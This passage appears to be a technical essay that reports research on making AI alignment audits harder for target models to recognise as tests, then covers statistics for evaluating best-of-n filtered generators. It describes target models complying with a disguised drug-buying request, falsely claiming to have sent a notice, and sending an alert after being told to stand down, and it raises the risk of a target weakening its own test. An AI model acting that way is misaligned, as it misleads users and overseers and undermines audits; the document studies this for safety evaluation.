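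### Results on four targets

The main experiment used 149 of Petri's 181 seed instructions and four targets, with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The researchers turned off Petri's option to go back and try a different message, so that each audit was one conversation. A copy of the target then compared the audits with 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions. These are the results for two rounds and four chains:

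| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The audits are still easy to recognise. Ignoring sampling error, these win rates imply that the total variation distance between the audits and the real transcripts is at least 0.28 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.65 for GPT-5.5. Some of that distance comes from subject matter, since the seed instructions cover situations that the 40 real transcripts do not.

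Targets also said less often that they suspected a test, and a human reader's ratings give some support for this result. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts that at least one model judge had flagged, nearly always without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers then paired audits with the same target and seed instruction, counting unflagged transcripts as showing no awareness. Awareness was lower with critique refinement in 31 pairs, higher in 4 and equal in 17.

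A higher win rate is not always an improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 already mistook ordinary audits of itself for real use 66% of the time, and eleven rounds of revision with the letter-probability version raised this to 83%. A judge that reversed its answers would identify the audit 83% of the time, so the lower bound on the distance between audits and real use rose from 0.18 to 0.42. The true distance may not have grown, but the higher win rate is not evidence that it shrank.

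Ahlqvist and colleagues estimate that a refined audit costs $19 to $34, depending on the target, or 18 to 29 times as much as an ordinary one. This estimate corrects for a fault in how their software reused earlier computation.

### Why revision helped more than extra candidates

Ahlqvist and colleagues varied the number of revision rounds and the number of parallel candidates separately, with Sonnet 4.6 as the target and 50 seed instructions. With one chain and 16 rounds of revision, the win rate rose from 9% to 34%. Best-of-n with two to eight candidates and no revision barely raised it.

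Sixteen rounds take far more computation than eight candidates, so this comparison favours revision. But the letter-probability version gave the same pattern when the researchers plotted results against computation, with up to 16 parallel candidates.

Their explanation is that a critique identifies a specific flaw, which the next version can remove, and these corrections accumulate. Extra candidates are only more draws from the auditor's usual output. Suppose 5% of the auditor's messages are clean, meaning free of a giveaway such as tool results that are too tidy. A batch of eight contains at least one clean message 34% of the time. Even if the selector always finds it, the chance that ten messages in a row are all clean is about 1 in 50,000. If each round of revision instead removes the giveaway half the time, 94% of messages are clean after four rounds, and ten in a row are all clean 54%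 of the time.

Plain best-of-n did help in the pilot experiments, where best-of-4 with letter probabilities did better than ordinary Petri on 13 seed instructions that regularly made targets suspicious. Choosing between candidates may help more when only some of them contain a glaring mistake. In the main method, the parallel chains also improved somewhat on revision alone, perhaps because different critiques had made the candidates more varied.

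A model judge scored seed adherence, meaning how well the auditor carried out its instruction, from 0 to 1. Adherence fell from 0.89 to 0.79 over 16 rounds of revision but stayed at its original level with extra candidates alone. A selector can only choose among messages the auditor has already written to follow the seed instruction, whereas repeated critiques can lead the auditor away from it.

### How the audits changed

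To see how the method changed the audits, the researchers had two model judges rate only the parts the auditor wrote. The researchers excluded Gemini, whose behaviour had changed least. The audits of the other three targets changed in much the same way. Scenarios became more detailed and took longer to reach the decisive moment. Users showed less harmful intent and put less pressure on the target. The share of audits that used all 30 turns rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8, and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

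Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that the targets' behaviour changed in different directions because they have different weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 resists blunt requests but is more likely to go along with harmful requests that look like routine work. In one ordinary audit, the system prompt openly described a darknet drug market and the user asked for MDMA. Every target refused to help. In the refined version, the system prompt read like a normal online shop's and the user asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched and returned a ranked list of sellers, then objected one turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused. Across all seeds, the number of Sonnet 4.6 transcripts that scored at least 5 out of 10 for this kind of compliance rose from 4 to 19.

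Opus 4.8 became more sycophantic and misreported its work more often. For instance, it told one user that a notice had gone to two people, though it could not send email. The number of transcripts with a high score for such problems rose from 5 to 14, probably because longer tasks with more tools gave it more chances to make false claims like this.

GPT-5.5's problems in ordinary audits came largely from drastic actions under pressure. In one audit, it was monitoring a power station and discovered that managers were hiding excess emissions. It alerted the regulator, was told to stand down, and later sent a second alert anyway. In the refined audit, emissions stayed within the permit, the plant manager was reachable, and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised one alert through the approved channel and left the remaining decisions to management. Across all seeds, the number of transcripts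 with a high score for unrequested initiative fell from 13 to 5.

Someone who ran only the refined audits would therefore learn more about Sonnet 4.6's compliance and less about GPT-5.5's behaviour in a crisis. Crises are rare in real use, but an alignment audit may be the only chance to see how a model handles one before its behaviour has real consequences. Best-of-n causes the same kind of loss elsewhere, but here the revisions probably caused most of it.

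Comparing models also becomes harder, because each target's copies shape its own audits, and two targets can face different tests under the same seed instruction. Sonnet 4.6's version of the power station audit did build up to a crisis, with every manager unreachable, and Sonnet 4.6 alerted the regulator. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have done the same.

The scoring may also account for part of the increase in concerning behaviour. Petri's judge gives at most 4 out of 10 to anything a target does after it indicates that it thinks the situation is a role-play or isn't real. Critique refinement makes such remarks rarer, so the same misbehaviour can receive a higher score. The results therefore don't show how much worse the targets behave when they believe a situation is real.

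### Keeping to the seed instruction

An auditor can make its messages more realistic by abandoning the test it was meant to run, which would make the higher win rates worthless. Adherence to the test fell modestly for three of the targets, but it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 was the target, critique writer and selector in its own audits. To find the cause of the drop in adherence, the researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. They used eight rounds of revision and the ten seed instructions for which adherence had dropped most in earlier experiments. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific aim of the seed instruction in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to help with high-stakes messages, which left those parts of the test unchanged.

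GPT-5.5 often supplied a complete rewritten message for the auditor to copy. Forbidding this did not raise adherence, which was 0.43 without the drafts and 0.49 with them. The test used ten seed instructions, chosen because they had gone badly, so the results can suggest where the problem lies but not how large it is in general.

Ahlqvist and colleagues then looked only at the seeds where adherence had fallen by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, and the win rates still rose for all four targets. In the version with eleven rounds and letter probabilities, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 13% to 37% on seeds where adherence had not fallen at all, almost the same gain as on the full set.

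Abandoned tests are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but an audit can follow its seed instruction and still be milder. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale on seeds with high adherence, and by 0.43 on all seeds. In most of the transcripts with the largest drops, the auditor still carried out the test but offered GPT-5.5 an approved way to raise its concerns. No one checked the adherence scores against human ratings.

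Ordinary tasks provide a better check because they contain no test that revision could soften. The researchers gave the auditor the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had it simulate the rest, and compared the result with the original session. Four rounds of revision raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the target, so critique refinement makes the simulated environment itself more convincing. But the best win rate for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was still below 20%.

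### Spending the same budget on more attempts

For roughly the cost of critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, so that it had room to go back and try different approaches. Audits had a median of eight branches for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. Picking the most realistic branch is best-of-n applied to whole conversations.

A branch can be chosen partly by luck, which makes its win rate too high in the comparisons used to choose it. The researchers therefore chose the branch using half of the real transcripts and measured its win rate on the other half, averaging over every balanced split.

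| Target | Ordinary audit | Best branch, same transcripts | Best branch, separate transcripts | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

The separate transcripts show that luck accounted for about half of the apparent gain over ordinary audits for Sonnet 4.6 and all of it for Opus 4.8. Without this check, choosing the best branch would have seemed almost as good as critique refinement.

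The branches were not ideal candidates, though, because they were several times longer than ordinary audits, which gave the judge more chances to spot a mistake. Later branches also drifted from the seed instruction, with adherence around 0.5 from the fourth branch on. A cleaner test of selection would run about 20 separate ordinary audits and keep the most realistic one. Together, those audits would cost as much as one refined audit of Sonnet 4.6.

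For all three targets, the most concerning branch from the extra attempts scored higher for misbehaviour than the refined audit. When the researchers excluded branches that had drifted from the seed instruction, the difference almost disappeared for Sonnet 4.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the branch scored 0.36 and the refined audit 0.35, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary audit. The researchers used the same scores to choose the branch and to report the result, so these figures probably still reflect some luck in the judge's scoring.

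Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more attempts for auditors who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible, because current models rarely seem to behave well just for a test. They argue that realism will matter more if models start doing so. Auditors can use both methods, and have good reason to, because the two exposed different weaknesses.

### The target as selector and judge

In the main experiment, copies of the target wrote the critiques, chose the messages and then judged the finished audits, so the win rate could have risen because the audits had adapted to that model's quirks.

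Selection is partly meant to adapt the messages to the target, since the target is the model that mustn't recognise the test. But the selector's immediate answer may differ from the answer a target would reach after longer reasoning.

To check whether the gains depended on the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judge the audits of GPT-5.5. Critique refinement still raised the win rate for both targets, though the size of the gain depended on the judge. This answers the main objection for coding audits, but the test covered only those, not the broader set of 149 seed instructions. Neither judge had seen labelled examples of refined audits, so the test also doesn't show how well a model could learn to recognise the new style.

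Letting the target influence its own audit also creates a security problem. A misaligned model could choose messages that it recognises as tests, or recommend changes that make a test easier to pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but didn't investigate it systematically. GPT-5.5's critiques show that a target can weaken its own test without any apparent intent. Using a different model for the critiques would reduce the risk, and in the role-swap test it also restored adherence.

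### Starting from real material

Revising messages can't fully make up for an artificial environment. Kissane and colleagues had improved realism by giving the auditor real system prompts and tools to copy. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried running the target inside the actual software that coding agents use, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still wrote the user's messages and the tool results. On 24 coding seeds, using this software without revision raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Adding four rounds of revision produced the highest win rate for each of the five targets tested, including 9% for GPT-5.5. On the ordinary coding tasks, however, the combination did not consistently beat the better of the two methods.

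The audits by Lim and Neo that continue real coding sessions don't need selection, and their judge rated them about as realistic as the original sessions. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate, and differences between seed instructions for 0.1%. In 900 such audits, no target said outright that it was in a test, and five expressed uncertainty about it. The seed instructions still produced the behaviour they were meant to elicit in 1% to 94% of cases, depending on the seed and the target.

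But these tests involved everyday temptations, such as a locked file or a colleague's password within reach, which fit easily into a real session. A plot to sabotage safety research would be much harder to introduce in three exchanges and would probably look suspicious however realistic the opening was.

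## How to evaluate and report a filtered generator

Readers can judge the results of the filtered audits because Ahlqvist and colleagues also reported results for ordinary audits, for different numbers of candidates and for a second judge. The filtered transcripts alone would have shown only that the messages looked convincing. How much a report needs to include depends on how the output will be used.

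### One good sample or a representative set

Someone who needs one picture for a poster, or one program that passes its tests, can check the kept sample directly, and it doesn't matter to them if the filter always favours the same kind of output. Someone who uses the kept samples to estimate how often something happens, to simulate a population, or to train another model also needs each kind of output to appear in the right proportion.

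Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for physics in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*. If exact checks follow, or if the work is exploratory, an inaccurate generator only wastes effort. But if physicists look for new phenomena by comparing real data with the generator's output, an error in the generator looks the same as a discovery.

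An alignment audit can test whether a behavior ever occurs or estimate how often it does. One realistic transcript in which a model sabotages its task shows that sabotage can happen, however the auditor chose the messages. A claim that the model does so in 2% of conversations depends on the whole set of transcripts.

### What to report

A reader needs to know the selection rule because rules with the same acceptance rate can have very different effects. In the example with four kinds of dog picture, best-of-4 and rejection sampling both keep one candidate in four, but the total variation distance from real photographs is 0.27 with best-of-4 and 0 with rejection sampling. The reader also needs to know whether the rule chose among candidates for each prompt or from one pool. The reported n should cover the whole selection process, since two rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-16.

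With best-of-n, the acceptance rate is always 1/n. With a hard threshold or rejection sampling, it depends on the generator, so researchers have to measure it. The rate limits how much more common the filter can make any output. At a rate of 25%, the limit is four times. Separate rates for each category are more useful than one overall rate. If a filter keeps 80% of cat images and 20% of hand images, it has changed the mix, but an overall rate of 50% wouldn't show this.

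The discriminator's training data determine which samples it scores as realistic. A discriminator trained on professional photographs will probably give higher scores to pictures that look professional. The report should also name the generator and settings that produced the generated examples, because a discriminator can fail when the settings change. It should identify the real examples too, so that the final test can use different ones.

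Unfiltered results on the same prompts separate the filter's contribution from the generator's. Results at several values of n are necessary because the effect can change direction. In the dog example, best-of-2 selection more than halves the distance from real photographs, but best-of-4 makes it larger than it is without selection. A temperature sweep and an unfiltered method with the same computing budget are also worth including, since either might achieve the same improvement.

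### Testing with a new judge

A higher score from the selector isn't evidence that the samples are better, because selecting on any score raises its mean. If the scores were uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, best-of-4 would raise their mean from 0.5 to 0.8 without improving the pictures.

A better test uses a held-out judge, a classifier that took no part in the selection. As with the simulated social media replies, this judge must be trained on filtered output. For the dog pictures, a new judge trained on best-of-4 pictures reaches 64% accuracy on them, compared with 60% for the ideal judge of unfiltered output on unfiltered pictures. That older judge has an accuracy of only 43% on the best-of-4 pictures, so relying on it would make the filtering look very successful.

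Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Applied to a filter, it has five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and filtered samples and label them.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the samples set aside.
5. Calculate the probability that guessing would give an accuracy at least this high.

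If the real and filtered distributions are identical, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. With n_test test samples, accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n_test). For 1,000 samples this is 1.6 percentage points, so accuracy exceeds 52.6% by chance only about 5% of the time.

The judge's individual predictions can reveal which kinds of sample the filter has made too rare: they are the kinds whose real examples the judge very confidently classes as real. For example, the ideal judge gives a picture of an indoor dog a 76% probability of being real when the filtered set is best-of-4, and 99.9% when it is best-of-16. If the judge compares pairs of samples instead, it should see each pair in both orders, because of position bias.

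### Limits of two-sample tests

If the classifier's accuracy is near 50%, the samples may match the real data, or the classifier may have failed to learn the differences (*Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, 2026). *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows that a weak classifier makes the test worse at finding real differences but doesn't make false alarms more likely.

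A small test set can also miss a real difference. Even the ideal judge is right only 54.5% of the time about the best-of-2 dog pictures. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 1,000 samples detects this difference 89% of the time, and a test on 200 samples only 35% of the time. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes these tests as unsuitable for small datasets, because the samples that train the classifier can't also test it. Cross-fitting helps by using each part of the data in turn as the test set. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a version of the test that is less sensitive to a poor classifier.

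With images, the classifier is often too accurate to be informative. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate real pictures from the output of several generators, none newer than 2023. Accuracy on faces was close to 100%. They then shrank the faces from 256×256 pixels to 16×16, which should remove fine artefacts, and trained new classifiers. The best one was still 86% accurate on faces from the generator StyleGAN2. Accuracy approached chance only when almost all of the picture was gone.

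If the judge identifies every picture correctly both before and after filtering, its accuracy can't show whether filtering changed the mix of pictures. A more useful test would give the judge only the information that matters for the intended use. For example, when Rafi and colleagues reduced each face to the positions of 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, accuracy fell to between 75% and 78%. A researcher could run a similar test before and after filtering to see whether selection had made the arrangement of facial features more or less realistic.

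Rafi and colleagues also recommend training several kinds of classifier, since one may find a difference that another misses. Evaluators should choose between them using only the training data, or the best result may be partly luck. But even if every possible classifier performed at chance, the generator might still be flawed, because it could have produced near-copies of the real samples that no classifier could tell from the originals.

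A very large test set causes the opposite problem. Badaracco and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to data drawn from one, so the model had exactly the right form. The test still rejected it once the test set grew larger than the training set, because a fit to limited data is never exact. When they included the uncertainty of the fit in the test, the same model passed even on the largest test sets they tried, 10 to 1,000 times the size of the training set. A filter changes the distribution more than a small fitting error does, so with a large enough test set, the test will nearly always reject the filtered generator. The accuracy, with its margin of error, is therefore more informative than the p-value (the probability from the fifth step).

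### Measuring lost variety

The judge's accuracy doesn't show whether the filtered samples look unrealistic or lack variety. Precision and recall separate the two problems, but recall can be misleading after filtering. It counts the real pictures that fall inside spheres around the generated ones. Each sphere's size depends on how far the generated picture is from its neighbours, so a garbled picture far from the others gets a large sphere that may contain many real pictures by accident. When a filter removes the garbled pictures, recall can fall even if the remaining pictures are as varied as the realistic ones were before.

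*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposes two more robust measures, density and coverage. Both use spheres centred on real pictures only, each reaching the picture's kth-nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated picture. Density is the average number of spheres that contain each generated picture, divided by k. A generated picture that lies only in the oversized sphere of one unusual photograph counts as 1 towards precision but as 1/k towards density.

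Coverage depends on the number of samples, which matters because a filter leaves fewer of them. If the real and generated distributions are identical, the expected coverage with N real and M generated pictures is approximately

1 − (N/(N + M))^k

If real and generated pictures come from the same distribution, expected coverage is 0.97 with k = 5 nearest neighbours and 10,000 pictures of each type. If a filter keeps 2,500 of the generated pictures at random, expected coverage falls to 0.67, even though the distribution hasn't changed. The filtered and unfiltered sets should therefore be the same size when their coverage is compared.

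Coverage also counts a sphere as fully covered when it contains only one generated picture, so it responds weakly to wrong proportions. Best-of-4 reduces indoor dogs from 40% to 13% of the pictures, but coverage is still 0.89 if generated pictures of each kind otherwise vary as the real ones do. Density can also hide bad pictures, because pictures in crowded regions can score above 1 and raise the average. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example in which two pictures score 1.5 and a bad one scores 0, so the average is 1, the value for a perfect match. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) also found density unreliable as the number of samples grew.

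Salvy and colleagues cap each generated picture's contribution to density at 1. For coverage, they count up to k generated pictures in each sphere, so a kind of picture that has become rarer adds less to the score. They then rescale both measures so that a score of 0.8 is equivalent to a set in which 80% of the samples are good.

When the important categories are known, counting the samples in each one is simpler and shows the proportions directly. The same person or classifier should label the real, unfiltered and filtered samples, so that labelling errors affect all three similarly. A count of zero doesn't prove that a category is gone, because a category absent from 1,000 samples could still make up 0.3% of the output. Counting also can't detect the loss of a category that nobody thought to count.

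Looking for near-duplicates is another way to check a generator's variety. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox, by which a sample of about √N outputs will probably contain a repeat if there are N equally likely outputs. They used software to find the most similar pairs of generated faces, then inspected those pairs by eye. For one GAN, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing duplicates, which suggests roughly 160,000 distinct faces. With another GAN, it took a batch of 500 to find a repeated aeroplane but only 50 to find a repeated car, so variety can differ greatly between categories.

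Best-of-n makes duplicates more common. If all the generator's outputs are equally likely and no two have the same score, a pair of kept samples is n²/(2n − 1) times as likely to match as an unfiltered pair. For best-of-16 the factor is 8.3, and a batch of about 140 faces would be as likely to contain a duplicate as an unfiltered batch of 400.

### Two studies that report the cost of selection

Two image studies from 2026 use many of these measures. Neither scores samples with a realism discriminator, so they are examples of good reporting but not direct evidence about such discriminators.

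*NoiseRater* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) selects the random noise used to train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to real pictures. It scores several noise patterns for each picture by how much they should help the model learn, and uses only the top-scoring one for training. The paper then compares pictures generated by the trained models with real ones.

| Noise selection | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
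|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.67 | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.459 |
| Best of 2 | 60.38 | 0.734 | 0.224 | 0.455 |
| Best of 4 | 59.97 | 0.741 | 0.207 | 0.438 |
| Best of 8 | 60.97 | 0.753 | 0.191 | 0.411 |
| Soft weighting of 4 | 59.42 | 0.739 | 0.221 | 0.453 |

Precision rose with every increase in pool size, while recall and coverage fell. FID was best with four candidates and got worse with eight. Reporting only FID for a pool of four would have shown an improvement but not the loss of variety.

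Soft weighting trains on all four noise patterns and gives higher-scoring ones more weight. It removed most of the loss in coverage and more than half of the loss in recall, but each training step took longer because the model had to process every pattern. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on the lowest-scoring patterns. Both precision and recall were worse than with no selection, so the scorer does more than raise quality by reducing variety. They also report that choosing one of four improved FID by 1.7 with the same number of training steps and by 1.1 with the same computing time.

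Image generators trained to imitate a slower model in one or a few steps are fast, but they tend to produce nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt. *TWIST* (Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye, 2026) introduces a small network that adjusts the starting noise to make the pictures more varied. The paper combines this network with a selection rule that builds a set one picture at a time, favouring candidates that have a high quality score and differ from those already in the set.

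The comparison applies the same rule to candidates made with and without TWIST, to separate the network's effect from that of selection. The table gives recall for the generator SDXL-Turbo, measured against pictures from the slower model, when the rule keeps 32 pictures per prompt.

| Candidates per prompt | Without TWIST | With TWIST |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no selection) | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| 64 | 0.157 | 0.260 |
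| 128 | 0.220 | 0.325 |

Both the network and the selection rule increased variety. Without the middle column, readers might have credited TWIST with the whole rise from 0.114 to 0.325. A larger pool increased recall here because the rule selects for variety as well as quality. Precision fell, which is the reverse of the pattern with NoiseRater. With 512 candidates, doubling the weight on quality reduced recall from 0.445 to 0.315.

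Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues report quality using measures other than their selector's own score. The same caution applies to measures of variety. Their selector compares pictures using features from DINOv2, and their main results use features from a larger version of that network, so they repeated the measurements with two unrelated networks. TWIST still increased variety, but its advantage over other methods was largest with DINOv2.

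### Rates measured on filtered samples

Lost variety matters most when someone uses the kept samples to measure how common something is. Suppose 10% of the indoor dogs are asleep and none of the other dogs are. Indoor dogs make up 40% of real photographs, so the true rate of sleeping dogs is 4%. The unfiltered generator also gives 4%, because it produces indoor dogs at the right rate. Best-of-4 reduces indoor dogs to 12.8%, so the measured rate of sleeping dogs falls to 1.3%. With best-of-16, the measured rate is about 0.003%, and 1,000 kept pictures have a 97% chance of containing no sleeping dogs.

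The bias can also be upward. If 10% of the beach dogs are wet and no other dogs are, the true rate is 2%, but best-of-4 gives 3.4% and best-of-16 gives 8.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to an audit. If a model misbehaves only in a kind of conversation that the selector ranks low, best-of-16 could make the model appear almost perfectly safe, even though every transcript looks realistic.

#### Reweighting

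Reweighting corrects the measured rate by counting kept samples more if their kind is too rare in the filtered output and less if it is too common. The correct weight is the sample's probability in the real data divided by its probability in the filtered output. This weight can be estimated by the new judge's odds, D/(1 − D), as in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019).

For best-of-4, the weights are 3.125 for indoor dogs, 0.76 for park dogs and 0.58 for beach dogs. Sleeping dogs make up 1.28% of the kept pictures, and multiplying by the indoor weight restores the true rate of 4%. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a small share of the pictures counts for a large share of the total. A thousand weighted pictures carry about as much information as 600 unweighted ones.

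Reweighting fails when the filter has removed nearly all of one kind of picture. With best-of-16, 1,000 weighted pictures give an estimate about as precise as two unweighted ones would. Three times out of four, the set contains no indoor dogs, and the estimated rate of sleeping dogs is 0%. If the set contains exactly one indoor dog, that picture has a weight of about 1,400, so the estimate is about 70% if the dog is asleep and 0% if it is awake. If a hard threshold excludes indoor dogs altogether, there are none to reweight.

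Saving the rejected candidates avoids much of this problem. A thousand pictures kept by best-of-16 come from 16,000 candidates, about 6,400 of which show indoor dogs. Weighting all the candidates by their density ratios gives a reliable estimate of 4% without generating more pictures. Weighting can't restore kinds of pictures that the generator never produced. It also doesn't work for audits that select messages, because the target never responds to the rejected ones, so auditors who want a rate also need to run some unfiltered audits.

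### A model report

A report on best-of-4 in the dog example could read as follows:

> For each prompt, a discriminator kept the highest-scoring of four candidates, with ties broken at random. It kept 10,000 of 40,000 pictures (a 25% acceptance rate). The discriminator had trained on real dog photographs and on unfiltered pictures from the same generator at the same settings. Selection reduced junk from 20% to 0.2% of the pictures and indoor dogs from 40% to 13%, and raised beach dogs from 10% to 34%. Among real photographs, 40% show indoor dogs and 20% show beach dogs. A new judge, trained on kept pictures and on photographs that the discriminator had not seen, was 64% accurate on unseen pictures, compared with 60% for unfiltered pictures. Sleeping dogs appear in 1.3% of the kept pictures, but the weighted estimate from all 40,000 candidates is 4%. The kept pictures are suitable for choosing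 an illustration but not for estimating how common anything is.

The report would also include results for other values of n on the same prompts. These figures assume an ideal judge. Coverage uses k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures.

| | Selector's mean score | New judge's accuracy | Coverage | Indoor dogs | Sleeping dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.56 | 50% | 0.97 | 40% | 4% |
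| Unfiltered | 0.44 | 60% | 0.94 | 40% | 4% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.54 | 54.5% | 0.96 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.59 | 64% | 0.89 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.65 | 81% | 0.54 | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The judge's accuracy and the coverage show that best-of-2 was the best of these settings for a representative set. A reader with only the selector's mean score would have chosen best-of-16.
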